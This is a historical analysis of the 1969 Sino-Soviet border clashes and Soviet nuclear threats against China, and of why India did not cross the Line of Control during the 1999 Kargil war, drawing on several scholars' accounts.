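China had about 50 nuclear warheads but very little to deliver them with. American intelligence estimated that it had fewer than ten liquid-fuelled, medium-range DF-2 missiles and a handful of bombers. The missiles could reach cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow. In November 1968 Mao told a visiting Australian communist that China was, in a sense, "still a non-nuclear power".

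An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten missiles would destroy all of them about 60 per cent of the time, compared with less than 8 per cent for the 50 scattered warheads in the earlier calculation. The attacker's odds are far better, but there is still a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile survives.

### Three clashes

An 1860 treaty made the Ussuri the border but left ownership of its islands open to dispute. China drew the line along the main shipping channel, which put Zhenbao on the Chinese side. The Soviet Union claimed everything up to the Chinese bank. In talks in 1964, Soviet negotiators accepted the main channel as the border and were ready to give up Zhenbao and other islands. Gerson's Russian sources put the number at 400, while the CIA thought Moscow would give up no more than 100 of the 700 that China wanted. The talks collapsed after Mao complained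 to Japanese visitors about the much larger territories that Russia had taken in the nineteenth century.

The March 1969 ambush took over a year to prepare. In January 1968, four Chinese were killed in a skirmish on another island, and China's military leadership ordered commanders to plan a counter-attack. Soviet patrols then became rarer, and the commanders had no chance to carry it out. When fights resumed the next winter, they drew up a new plan for Zhenbao, which Mao approved. The orders were to strike suddenly, avoid getting entangled and bring back proof, such as photographs or captured weapons.

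On the night of 1 March, Chinese troops dug foxholes on the island and ran a telephone line back to their bank. The next morning, 20 to 30 Chinese border guards walked openly across the ice, shouting Maoist slogans. Soviet guards came out to order them off, as they had many times before. The front row of Chinese, who seemed to be unarmed, scattered, and the row behind opened fire. Seven Soviets died at once, including the commander of the outpost. Reinforcements arrived, and after nearly two hours the Chinese withdrew to their side of the river.

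The China Project's *How close, exactly, were Russia and China to nuclear war?* (2021) says that the two governments agreed on little beyond the first Chinese steps onto the ice, and disagreed even on the time of day. Historians now agree on much more. Goldstein interviewed 11 Russian and seven Chinese specialists and found a consensus in both countries that China had planned and carried out an ambush. The Chinese historians' agreement is strong evidence because they took some risk in contradicting the official version.

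Thomas Robinson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1972) concludes that the Russians began the second battle, on 15 March, and that it involved several thousand regular troops, whereas the first had involved only local forces. Over nine hours, the Soviet side used at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, fired about 10,000 artillery rounds and flew 36 aircraft sorties against some 2,000 Chinese. It also used the Grad, a truck that launches 40 rockets, for the first time. Most of Gerson's Russian sources say the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, debated whether to allow the rockets, but two say a local commander used them without permission. The Soviets lost a secret new tank, the T-62, which is still in a military museum in Beijing, and lost more men trying to recover it.

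This was the most force the Soviet Union used in one place during the crisis. When Chinese troops later returned to the island, Soviet forces did not try to clear it again. The CIA gives two reasons: a new battle might have set off others along the border, and Moscow wanted to show it would give up the island in a final settlement.

Smaller incidents continued through the early summer. On 13 August, Soviet troops with tanks and two helicopters ambushed a Chinese force at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, China's far western region, and killed 38 soldiers. The site was a few miles from a Soviet railhead and hundreds of miles from any Chinese one. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, concluded from a map that no Chinese commander would have chosen to attack there.

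Sources disagree sharply on casualties in the 1969 clashes. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, gives a higher Soviet death toll for 2 March than the Soviet foreign ministry did. doc.surf's *Sino-Soviet border conflict*, a much weaker source, lists competing totals for the whole conflict.

| Fight | Soviet losses | Chinese losses | Source |
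|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 31 dead, 14 wounded | Unknown | Gerson, from the Soviet foreign ministry |
| 2 March | About 50 dead | Not given | Burr |
| 15 March, Robinson's earlier estimate | 60 casualties | 800 casualties | Gerson |
| 15 March, Robinson's later estimate | 140 casualties | 39 casualties | Gerson |
| 13 August | Not given | 38 dead | Gerson |
| Whole conflict | 58 dead, 95 wounded | 72 dead and 68 wounded (Chinese sources) or 800 dead (Soviet sources) | doc.surf |

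The two casualty estimates for 15 March come from the same scholar but imply different winners. One has China losing 13 men for every Soviet casualty, while the other has the Soviet Union losing more than three for every Chinese casualty. The CIA called the battle a severe defeat for Mao's border units, but according to Chinese accounts that Goldstein cites, Soviet armour achieved very little at Zhenbao. If each side's count of its own dead is right, about 130 soldiers died in the whole conflict. Both governments had reasons to undercount their dead, but the Soviet claim of 800 Chinese dead looks like propaganda or a bad guess.

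### Why China ignored the first threats

After the second battle, Moscow both offered talks and made threats. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on a line left over from the years of alliance. The Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Moscow formally proposed border talks on 29 March and again on 11 April. China answered the second proposal by asking Moscow to calm down and wait.

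The Soviet Union made its threats mostly by radio and newspaper. In a Mandarin broadcast on 15 March, it told Chinese listeners that its rockets had a practically unlimited range and could carry nuclear warheads, and that China had nothing like them. When Western newspapers reported this as a nuclear threat, Moscow called the reports a false rumour. It continued to make such hints and denials all year. Gerson finds that Soviet leaders never made a direct nuclear threat themselves.

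In his account, China's leaders had not expected the fighting to grow because they had meant the ambush as a single, limited blow to deter the Soviet Union. They thought of it as defensive. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told the regional commander that this was a local border war and that China did not want to expand it. After 15 March, Mao reportedly told the army to stop fighting. The Soviet attack could be seen as simple revenge, which left the two sides even. Soviet leaders, however, could not guess what China might do next if it was willing to attack a country so much stronger than itself.

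Gerson suggests that Beijing did not then answer the Soviet offers and threats for three reasons: Mao was busy with a party congress that ran through most of April, an outside enemy was useful at that congress, and the leadership thought a major war unlikely. He has no Chinese archival document that settles the question. In a memo of 3 April, Zhou called the Soviet moves "an empty show of strength", and the repeated offers of talks probably made them look even less serious. As late as 11 July, four senior marshals reported that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a large war in the foreseeable future.

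Goldstein's evidence suggests that Chinese leaders also doubted Soviet capacity to invade. Zhou reasoned that the Soviet Far East was too undeveloped to be a base for invading China any time soon. If Mao believed that his army was the stronger one in the area and that the Soviet Union would not use its rockets without a ground invasion, he could ignore broadcasts about them without being reckless.

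The two scholars disagree more sharply about why Mao attacked. Goldstein doubts that the Soviet build-up or the invasion of Czechoslovakia explains it, and thinks Mao wanted an external threat to reunite a country divided by his Cultural Revolution. Yang, whose work Goldstein draws on, also puts domestic mobilisation first, and quotes Mao as remarking that letting the Soviets in would help with it. Gerson follows Taylor Fravel in objecting that China had been in worse turmoil for years without starting a border war, and that March 1969 was relatively calm. The objection is fair, but Mao could have had both motives. To the extent that he wanted his people to feel threatened, the first Soviet threats served his purpose.

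### How the threats became believable

In June the Soviet Union moved bombers to Siberia and Mongolia, where they practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. In August it announced that a former deputy commander of its strategic rocket forces would run the Far Eastern military district. According to Gerson, it also began asking the United States and the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy what they would think of an attack.

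The Soviet Union made its boldest approach on 18 August, when Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch in Washington what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman, caught by surprise, said he couldn't predict exactly, but that the United States would be seriously concerned and would want to stay out. On 27 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters that Moscow had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about such a strike, but he didn't mention that it had also asked the Americans.

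Burr's documents include other warnings of this kind. The Soviet military attaché in Tehran said that Moscow would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked with major forces, which is a much easier threat to believe than a threat of an unprovoked strike. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet official at the United Nations, told an American diplomat that China was wrong to think the Kremlin would hold back its larger nuclear weapons.

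American officials disagreed about what Davydov's question meant. The State Department treated it as a curiosity and put the chance of a Soviet strike well below 50 percent. Kissinger wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing the American response to a real plan, or both.

Gerson argues that the August ambush and the Soviet Union's talks with other governments about attacking China changed minds in Beijing. The ambush could not pass for revenge, as the March battle had, so it suggested that the Soviet Union had wider aims. Gerson thinks the talks mattered more. A newspaper could print vague boasts about rockets without consequence, but a government that discussed a particular attack with other governments seemed to be preparing one. Because the Americans took the question seriously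 enough to publicise it, Chinese leaders concluded that the danger had to be real.

Chinese leaders already feared a Soviet attack before Helms's briefing. On 15 March, Mao told colleagues that China's nuclear bases should prepare to be bombed. A State Department analysis in early June detected a "genuine fear" of attack behind Chinese propaganda, according to Burr. Later that month, a Chinese statement cited an American newspaper's report that Moscow was making soundings about a nuclear war. Over the summer, Zhou told a Pakistani visitor that he worried about a pre-emptive attack and that China would respond with a war without boundaries.

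Gerson knows about most of this but argues that China took few practical steps until Helms spoke. The dates do not fit this argument well. China's first order, which set up an air-defence group under Zhou to prepare evacuations, is dated 27 August. Helms spoke in Washington on the same date, but Beijing was 12 hours ahead, and American newspapers carried the story on the 28th. The first order therefore probably came before the news, though the general mobilisation of the border provinces on 28 August could have been a response to it.

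The fighting in Xinjiang explains the earlier order better. In Yang's account, as Gerson reports it, Mao had agreed with the marshals in July, but the ambush there on 13 August surprised him and made him reconsider the likelihood of a major war. The soundings then seemed to confirm his new fear. The CIA also credits a mixture of troop movements and warnings, and adds that Chinese diplomats were reporting home that foreign governments no longer ruled out a Soviet air strike. It found that local reprisals alone had not moved Mao, who was willing to lose more men than Moscow had expected, but that the prospect of a much larger conflict had.

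### The airport meeting and the nuclear alert

In early September Kosygin went to Hanoi for the funeral of Ho Chi Minh and asked the Vietnamese to pass on to the Chinese a proposal for a meeting. Mao took several days to agree. Chinese leaders were so suspicious that they put troops around Beijing airport on alert, in case Kosygin's aircraft was full of commandos. Soviet forces had used a similar trick in Czechoslovakia the year before.

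Kosygin and Zhou met at the airport on 11 September. Zhou immediately raised the rumours of a strike. He said the Soviets must know how limited China's nuclear arsenal was, and that China was busy with problems at home and did not want a war. But he warned that if the Soviet Union destroyed its nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight to the end. China was relying on the threat of conventional war to make up for its weak nuclear arsenal, whereas states usually rely on nuclear weapons to make up for a weak army.

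The meeting with Kosygin was meant to calm things down, but it made Beijing more afraid. Kosygin said that his country had no interest in war. When Chinese leaders reviewed the minutes, they noticed that he had never ruled out a nuclear strike. They also learned that no senior Soviet officials had met him when he landed at home, and concluded that he might have been speaking only for himself. On 16 September, a London newspaper published an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, who wrote that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of an attack only afterwards.

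China tested two nuclear devices, on 23 and 29 September. Some scholars see the tests as a warning to Moscow. Gerson is sceptical, because China usually advertised its tests but waited until October to announce these, with very little publicity.

Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, expected an attack on 1 October, China's national day. He had aircraft moved away from Beijing and obstacles put on runways. He also wanted to drain a large reservoir so that the Soviets couldn't blow up its dam, until Zhou pointed out that this would flood the communities downstream. No attack came. Chinese leaders had now been wrong twice, about the airport and the holiday, but they concluded that an attack must still be coming.

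A Soviet delegation was due in Beijing on 20 October to open border talks, and Mao and Lin feared that its aircraft might be carrying nuclear weapons. On 14 October the party told its leaders to leave the capital. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while senior officers moved into a command post under a mountain west of Beijing. On 18 October Lin issued orders without asking Mao first, including one for the missile force to prepare to launch. Gerson describes this as the only time that China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin insisted that only Mao could approve a launch. His order also covered the DF-3, a newer missile that was not yet in service, which shows that he did not know exactly what weapons he had.

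The delegation landed without incident, and talks began on 20 October. But Soviet intelligence might have seen the alert preparations and taken them for the start of an attack, and Moscow might then have struck first. Moscow's attempt to frighten China into negotiating had led China to ready its missiles. These weeks look closer to what Bell and Macdonald call a firestorm than to a staircase, because control on the Chinese side was slipping.

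### Why the Soviet Union went no further

The Soviet Union did not invade China, seize Chinese territory or strike the nuclear sites. It may never have wanted to. Shevchenko, who later defected to the United States, wrote in his memoirs that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had argued for getting rid of the Chinese threat with an unrestricted nuclear attack. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, replied that this would mean world war, and that a few bombs would not destroy a country of China's size. The CIA found no evidence that any member of the Politburo was advocating a strike, which is compatible with Shevchenko's account because Grechko did not join the Politburo until 1973.

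Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, but some evidence that it gave more thought to a conventional one. American intelligence judged a conventional air strike the most attractive Soviet military option, though still a poor one. If the threats were meant only to get China to talk, Moscow had no plan to carry them out, so nothing deterred it from doing so. In that case, it would have stopped at about the same point even if China had had no nuclear weapons.

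Chinese nuclear retaliation seems to have been a lesser worry for those in Moscow who considered a strike. Gerson, drawing on a Soviet diplomat's later account and a 2003 article by Goldstein, concludes that most Soviet military specialists did not expect China's arsenal to survive a first strike. American analysts thought Soviet leaders could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, but they were working out what a cautious government ought to think. The testimony Gerson uses is closer to the decision, although much of it dates from decades later, when admitting to fear of a few primitive missiles might have been embarrassing.

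The evidence for Soviet fear of a long land war is stronger. Chinese forces could have threatened Vladivostok, Khabarovsk and the railway that supplied them. Shevchenko describes a Politburo terrified of invasion by millions of Chinese. Some officials thought that only nuclear weapons could stop such an attack, and a few wanted to lay nuclear mines along the border. Shevchenko is an imperfect witness. Burr calls his memoir controversial, and Shevchenko himself was passing nuclear threats to the Americans in September 1969. But the Soviet buildup that followed supports his account, since it would have been unlikely if the government had felt safe on the ground. Between 1969 and 1972 the Soviet Union added 18 to 20 divisions in the Far East, by Goldstein's count, while China added two near the border.

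The American reaction probably mattered least, at least in August and September. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had prepared to attack more than 130 Soviet cities and bases with nuclear weapons if Moscow struck China, but Gerson finds nothing in the archives to support this. American officials decided to stay neutral, though Kissinger wanted to lean quietly towards China. One of his aides, William Hyland, wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might even solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Moscow's soundings suggest that it cared what Washington thought, but it could not read these memos, and all it had heard from Stearman was that the United States would want to keep out. In late September Kissinger was still worried that American silence might look like consent.

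So the Soviet Union was restrained mainly by how little it stood to gain (a small *b* in the earlier model) and how long a land war might last (a large *c*). China's arsenal may have added some doubt, but it also gave Moscow a target, since the most frightening part of the Soviet campaign was the threat to attack China's nuclear sites.

### What the threats won

On 7 October China announced it would negotiate, and said explicitly that its main concern was a possible raid on its nuclear installations. It dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were "unequal", a condition that had blocked talks since 1964. It also stopped sending patrols to test the border, at least for a while. Gerson calls this a rare case of successful nuclear compellence, which makes it an exception to Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding that such threats seldom work.

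The Soviet threats were a small success. Mao had told Zhou to prepare for negotiations as early as 22 March. In May China agreed to lower-level talks about river navigation and said it was willing to discuss the border if Moscow met its condition. The threats therefore affected the timing and terms of the talks much more than whether China would ever talk. Beijing gave up little by agreeing to negotiate, since it could still refuse every Soviet demand.

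China refused to accept a settlement on Soviet terms, though its negotiators complained that the Soviet atomic bomb was hanging over the talks, and the dispute lasted for decades. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union paid for a huge permanent army in the Far East, which had grown from 22 divisions to 45 by 1973–74, according to figures Goldstein uses. He thinks this build-up pushed China towards the United States, which was about the worst result Moscow could have had from the crisis short of war.

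China and the Soviet Union normalised relations in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev visited Beijing. A 1991 agreement assigned Zhenbao to China, according to Weapons and Warfare. Soviet negotiators had been ready to give China the island in 1964. The two countries settled the last of their border in 2004, according to CDiSS Commentary's *The Island That Changed History*, and both parliaments ratified the agreement in 2005.

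## Why India did not cross the Line of Control at Kargil in 1999

India fought for more than two months in 1999 to recover mountain posts that Pakistani troops had seized, but its government never let soldiers or aircraft cross the Line of Control. Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, argues that Pakistan's nuclear weapons deterred India from crossing. If he is right, India should face much the same limit in every war with Pakistan. Tarapore attributes the restraint to the particular conditions of that year, which he thinks no longer apply, and this would make Kargil a poor guide to how far India would go in another war.

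### The Pakistani plan

Both armies used to leave their highest posts each winter to escape the cold and avalanches. In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers moved on foot and by helicopter into about 130 posts that Indian troops had left for the winter, most of them at 14,000 to 18,000 feet. The heights overlook the road from Srinagar through Kargil to Leh, which India needs to supply Ladakh and its troops on the disputed Siachen glacier. Lambeth (2012), in *Airpower at 18,000'*, cites Indian estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 intruders, with four or five times as many men bringing up supplies. At least 18 artillery batteries supported the intruders, mostly from Pakistan's side of the line.

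Many of the Pakistani soldiers wore civilian clothes, and Pakistan transmitted fake militant radio traffic so that Indian listeners would mistake them for Kashmiri insurgents. Pakistani ministers stuck to this story throughout the war. On 27 May the foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, said that nobody knew who the infiltrators were. Sood notes that Indian intelligence had intercepted a call the night before between Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, and his chief of general staff. The call showed that the army had planned and carried out the operation.

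Lambeth thinks the planners counted on nuclear weapons to cancel out India's larger forces, and probably also expected foreign governments to force a halt within about a week, leaving Pakistan holding the heights. Other evidence suggests that nuclear weapons were only part of their thinking, because the plan was older than the 1998 tests. *Restraint as a Successful Strategic Tool in Kargil Conflict 1999* (2025), which Pandey wrote as an Indian colonel in 2007–08, dates the plan to 1987, when Pakistan's foreign minister vetoed it as militarily untenable and politically indefensible. Benazir Bhutto later rejected it twice as prime minister. Musharraf had worked on the plan in earlier posts, and preparations began in earnest when he took over the army in October 1998.

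Pakistani officials also thought the Indian army was worn out. India's defence spending had fallen from 3.6 per cent of GDP in 1987 to 2.3 per cent in 1998, and the army was short of 13,000 junior officers. Pandey quotes the chief intelligence adviser to Pakistan's prime minister as saying that India could not mount any conventional operation. Planners who believed this had less need to rely on nuclear weapons to deter an Indian attack.

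### The order to stay behind the line

Two shepherds reported the intruders on 3 May. An Indian patrol went to check and disappeared. According to Ganguly, the local brigade commander first estimated at least 100 intruders and raised this to 800 by mid-May. On 19 May, the general commanding India's main force in Kashmir still expected to deal with the problem locally.

On 11 May the army asked the air force for armed helicopters. The air chief, Anil Tipnis, resisted for nearly two weeks. He thought helicopters would be "sitting ducks" for Pakistani missiles. He also thought the cabinet had to approve any use of air power near the line because the risk of escalation was so high. Lambeth dates the decisive cabinet committee meeting to 25 May, though Sood puts the decision a day earlier. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the prime minister, told the air force to start at dawn. Tipnis asked if his aircraft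 could cross the line while attacking targets on India's side. Vajpayee replied, "No. No crossing the LoC."

Tipnis asked only to fly over Pakistani territory on the way to targets in Indian territory, not to bomb it. Force's *Life in Silos* calls the order an anomaly because Indian politicians had traditionally kept out of operational matters. The record of this exchange is Tipnis's own account, published in 2006, which gives no reason for Vajpayee's answer. Pandey quotes Tipnis as saying that the government wanted "to ensure there is no escalation", which could refer to a nuclear war, a larger conventional war or both.

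The air strikes began on 26 May, and India lost two fighters and a helicopter in the first three days. On the second day a MiG-27's engine failed after its pilot fired rockets well above the safe altitude, and Pakistani troops captured him. A missile then hit a MiG-21 helping to search for him. Its pilot, Ajay Ahuja, ejected safely, but his captors shot him. On 28 May another missile brought down an Mi-17 helicopter, the only one in its group of four without flares to decoy heat-seeking missiles. India then stopped using the Mi-17s as gunships, fitted flares to its fighters and attacked from beyond the missiles' reach. Lambeth reports that Pakistani forces fired more than 100 missiles during the war but hit no Indian aircraft after 28 May.

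Pakistan's air force stayed out of the battle. Its F-16s usually patrolled 10 to 20 miles behind the line, while Indian fighters circled on the other side. Pilots sometimes locked their radars onto each other, but nobody fired. Tipnis later said he had personally authorised his escort pilots to chase Pakistani fighters back across the line if the Pakistanis attacked. A single dogfight could therefore have broken the cabinet's rule without a cabinet decision. Accidents were also a danger. On 24 June Indian fighter-bombers may have come within moments of bombing a place where Musharraf and Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, were meeting troops.

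### The cost of fighting uphill

India moved five infantry divisions and five independent brigades to the area and mobilised about 200,000 troops in all. These numbers were of limited use on a bare ridge, where Indian soldiers had to climb 4,000 to 5,000 feet in thin air without cover. Pandey writes that they were exposed to automatic and artillery fire for eight to ten hours at a time. The first assaults on Tololing and Tiger Hill, two of the most important heights, failed.

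Vajpayee's order not to cross the Line of Control made it harder to clear the intruders. Troops had to attack from the front and along the spurs, where the defenders expected them, and aircraft could not hit the supply lines on the far side. A former army chief called clearing the intruders without crossing "an impractical proposition".

The army came to rely more on artillery, including 155-millimetre Bofors howitzers. According to Ganguly, it had retaken 21 positions by early June. It captured two important positions near Dras and Batalik between 14 and 16 June, and regained control of the whole Batalik area on 20 June. The war ended on 26 July, when India had cleared the last of the intrusions.

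Pandey gives India's losses as 461 killed and 683 wounded, and Pakistan's as 745 killed. A list that the Pakistani army briefly put on its website in 2010 had about 450 names. The difference matters because Ganguly classes Kargil as a war on the usual test of 1,000 battle deaths. Pandey's figures add up to 1,206 deaths, but with the Pakistani list the total is about 910. Kargil would then drop out of datasets that already contain hardly any wars between nuclear-armed states.

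### The wider war that India prepared

Pandey describes three options the Indian government had in May. It could declare war and seize territory in the plains of Punjab, where its advantage in tanks and aircraft would matter most. It could fight along the whole Line of Control but leave the international border further south alone. Or it could begin with diplomacy, at the risk that the intruders would dig in before the short summer fighting season ended.

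The armed forces preferred a full-scale war, according to Pandey, who writes that India had 2.5 times as many troops as Pakistan and better equipment. The army's leaders were willing to settle for fighting along the whole Line of Control. The air force wanted to bomb the supply chain behind the captured heights. Most of the public also wanted a full-scale war, and the caretaker government faced an election within months. The cabinet instead limited the fighting to the places where the intruders were and kept Indian forces on their own side of the Line of Control.

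According to Tarapore in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the army nonetheless prepared a big counter-offensive into Pakistan while its first attacks at Kargil were failing, but never got the order to launch it. Vinod Patney, who commanded the air campaign, said his forces had been ready for "a full-fledged war" for some days before 25 May. Victorious commanders tend to overstate how ready they were, but preparations by both services are fair evidence that a lack of means did not keep India from crossing the line.

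### What Pakistan signalled

On 27 May Sharif told Pakistanis that for the first time in their history they could be confident of meeting an armed attack "on equal terms". Sood takes this as the first indirect reference to nuclear weapons in the crisis. Three days later Shamshad Ahmad, the top official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, warned India about its air operations: "We will not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal".

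On 1 June a Pakistani spokesman took some of this back. He said Ahmad had not meant nuclear weapons, only that Pakistan would defend itself as it had when it shot down two Indian jets that it accused of crossing the line. India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, called the original statement "utterly irresponsible". Sood thinks Ahmad was speaking to a domestic audience. Ganguly says most observers and Indian leaders heard a veiled nuclear threat, and points out that those leaders later looked for ways to fight Pakistan without setting off a nuclear war. This is good evidence of what worried them after Kargil, but less so of what worried them in May.

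Bruce Riedel, who handled South Asia on President Clinton's National Security Council, made a more serious claim. NDTV quotes him as saying that on the morning of 4 July the CIA's daily brief reported that Pakistan "was preparing its nuclear weapons for deployment and possible use". He called the intelligence "very compelling". When his essay on the crisis first appeared in 2002, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported his claim that the army had mobilised the arsenal without Sharif's knowledge. Dawn later reported that Pakistan was preparing nuclear-tipped missiles and that Clinton told Sharif about them.

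Musharraf denied moving any nuclear weapons, and India denied moving its own. Sood suggests that American satellites may have seen activity at a missile test range and at an air base that housed nuclear-capable aircraft. He cites the political scientist Vipin Narang, who found the evidence of preparations ambiguous. Crews at such places could have been arming missiles or only moving them out of reach of an Indian air strike.

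Musharraf also claimed that Pakistan's nuclear weapons were not operational at the time. Wise, in *Brinksmanship in the Kargil Heights*, finds this hard to believe, because the most plausible history of the programme is that Pakistan had built a bomb a fighter could carry by 1995. Musharraf had an obvious motive for the denial, since he would otherwise have had to admit preparing for nuclear war over a few ridges, possibly without his prime minister's knowledge. Riedel had less reason to invent the story, but he was reporting what the CIA concluded, not weapons movements he had seen himself.

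Whoever is right about July, these signals cannot explain why India stopped at the line, because Vajpayee gave his order five days before Ahmad's statement and almost six weeks before the CIA's warning. If he gave it out of fear of nuclear war, Pakistan's arsenal was enough to cause that fear without any threat. India did not visibly change course after the signals either. Sood writes that it did not respond to the reported preparations, and that they backfired on Pakistan.

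### The case that nuclear weapons restrained India

A comparison with 1965 is the best evidence for Ganguly's view. In both years, Pakistan sent soldiers disguised as locals into Indian-held Kashmir. Wise notes that in 1965 India opened a second front in Punjab within a week of the Pakistani attack, and that Pakistan escalated when its own plan failed. By 1999, both countries had nuclear weapons. This time India kept the fighting in the mountains, and Pakistan let its outposts fall without sending aircraft or reinforcements.

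Waltz thought it obvious that nuclear weapons helped to prevent escalation. Wise agrees that they helped but calls the conclusion "anything but obvious", because much else had changed in the 34 years since the 1965 war.

Ganguly reaches his answer by ruling out the alternatives. Besides public anger and the coming election, he cites the 1998 nuclear tests, which showed that this government was willing to defy world opinion. He also argues that American intervention cannot explain how the war ended, because the fighting continued well after Washington tried to stop it.

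India's nuclear tests had brought sanctions and isolation, so it had more reason to want friends in 1999 than before. Pandey ranks ending that isolation second among the government's goals, after stabilising the economy. Foreign affairs officials advised restraint partly because talks with Washington had begun to favour India.

The Americans were also pressing India directly. India's deputy ambassador in Washington at the time recalls in Open's *Kargil and Clinton* that he and his colleagues received warnings "wherever we went" not to cross the line. Some Americans thought even the bombing on India's own side was excessive, so at least part of this pressure came after Vajpayee's order. But he could have guessed what Washington wanted before any warning came.

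V. P. Malik, the army chief, has supported both sides of the argument. He has attributed India's restraint to the need for international support, but in his book he calls Kargil a limited war "under the nuclear shadow". The Wire's *Kargil @ 25* quotes him as writing that "space below the threshold was available, but it had to be exploited carefully". He evidently believed that India could use more force without provoking a nuclear reply, but that nobody knew exactly how much more.

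### Tarapore's conditions

CSEP's *India's Military Strategy in Kargil* (2022) summarises an argument Tarapore made at a seminar in New Delhi. He said that India was competing for international support in 1999, above all from the United States, so the government told the military to stay behind the line. He argued that India has since become less sensitive to what other countries think. He accepts that nuclear weapons might deter India in a future war, but says that Kargil "offers no assurances" of it and that India may take much greater risks next time.

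Several of the scholars and officers in the room disagreed because they thought restraint had been part of India's political culture since independence, and so did not depend on the conditions of 1999. Another participant objected that India had attacked towards Lahore in 1965, and had defied American wishes and a largely hostile world in 1971. This objection weakens the cultural explanation most, but Tarapore also has to explain why India could ignore Washington in 1971 and not in 1999. Pandey's description of the period suggests an answer. India was under sanctions, Russia was too absorbed in its own troubles to help, and the United States was the only superpower left.

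Tarapore also thinks Indian restraint comes partly from the solutions the armed forces prefer. That does not fit Kargil well. On Pandey's account, the armed forces, the public and the political parties all pressed for a wider war, while foreign-policy officials advised restraint and the cabinet imposed it.

The strictness of the order is a further reason to doubt that nuclear fear was the whole explanation. An armoured offensive in Punjab could have taken a large part of Pakistan's territory and destroyed much of its army, which are two of the conditions Kidwai later gave for nuclear use. A jet that strayed over a ridge for a minute on its way to a target in India would have met none of them. Fear of nuclear war is therefore a good explanation for why India did not attack in Punjab, but a poor one for why Vajpayee refused Tipnis the extra airspace. Diplomacy explains that refusal better,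 because a government that tells the world it has never crossed the line needs the claim to be literally true.

But Vajpayee did not have Kidwai's list, which dates from 2002. In May 1999 Pakistan had been an open nuclear power for only a year, and Indian leaders had little idea where its threshold for nuclear use lay. A cautious prime minister might have chosen to stop well short of it, and the Line of Control was the obvious place to stop because both sides knew where it was.

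### If the assaults had failed

From late May to the middle of June, the worst weeks of the war, India was losing men on the slopes, had just lost three aircraft and had an army ready to attack elsewhere. Vajpayee still kept the order not to cross the Line of Control, which is the strongest evidence that his restraint did not depend on quick success.

The evidence from Kargil is not conclusive, because India won its mid-June victories before Vajpayee was forced to choose whether to cross the Line of Control. When attacks failed in early June, India still had time to try again. Had they kept failing until late August, snow would have been approaching and his caretaker government would have faced an election with Pakistani troops still above the highway. Riedel recalled that US officials feared India would tire of its casualties and attack somewhere easier along the line. No available cabinet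 record shows what Vajpayee would have done.

The most likely next step would have been the army's fallback option, an attack across the Line of Control elsewhere in Kashmir. India would have lost much of its foreign sympathy, but the attack would not have threatened Pakistan's survival. In the earlier model, India had little to gain from crossing (a small *G*) while the uphill attacks were working, and much more if they failed. It might then have crossed even if it feared Pakistan's nuclear weapons no less than before. India's response to a failed campaign would have shown how much it valued American goodwill, but probably not where its nuclear ceiling was, unless the government had gone on to attack in Punjab.

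### How American pressure ended the war

Pakistan had expected other governments to restrain India, but they put pressure on Pakistan instead. India gave them transcripts of the intercepted calls, and their own intelligence was consistent with them. When Aziz came to Delhi on 12 June to propose a ceasefire and a joint review of the line, India refused to negotiate until the intruders had gone. The G8 and the European Union called on Pakistan to respect the line, and even China, Pakistan's closest partner, advised a return to the old positions. The US Congress began to consider a resolution to suspend international loans to Pakistan.

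In late June General Anthony Zinni, who ran American military operations in the region, told Sharif bluntly to end the fighting. An American diplomat then assured India that Zinni had refused to link a Pakistani withdrawal to the wider dispute over Kashmir.

Sharif flew to Washington and met Clinton for about three hours on 4 July, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Official on President's Meeting* (1999). In the account that Outlook's *Excerpts* reprints, Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis and told Sharif he had a statement ready that would put all the blame on Pakistan, and Sharif "went ashen". Their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (Clinton 1999) committed them to restoring the Line of Control, with a ceasefire to follow once that was done. Sharif had wanted Clinton to mediate over Kashmir, but he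 got only a promise that Clinton would take "a personal interest" in restarting talks between India and Pakistan.

The fighting did not stop at once. Sharif announced the withdrawal on television on 12 July, still pretending that the men on the heights were independent fighters, and the first of them had left by 14 July. India had been winning for two weeks before the Washington meeting, so it did not need American pressure to avoid defeat. But that pressure spared India from having to storm every remaining post, and it gave Sharif an excuse to order a retreat that his generals might otherwise have resisted. *Open* reports that Clinton thought Sharif had come partly to get that excuse.

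Nuclear weapons affected the outcome here too, by drawing in the United States. American officials worked hard to end a small mountain war because they feared it could become a nuclear one. Pakistan correctly expected that fear to bring the United States in, but misjudged which side it would take. India's restraint probably helped, because Pakistan was plainly the only side that had crossed the Line of Control. If Indian troops had been fighting inside Pakistan by July, Clinton would have found it much harder to demand that only Pakistan withdraw.

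Many Indians were angry that their government stopped when the army was finally winning. India recovered its own ground with air strikes, heavy artillery and thousands of infantry, but it used them only on its own side of the line.

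## Why the Galwan clash of 2020 stayed limited

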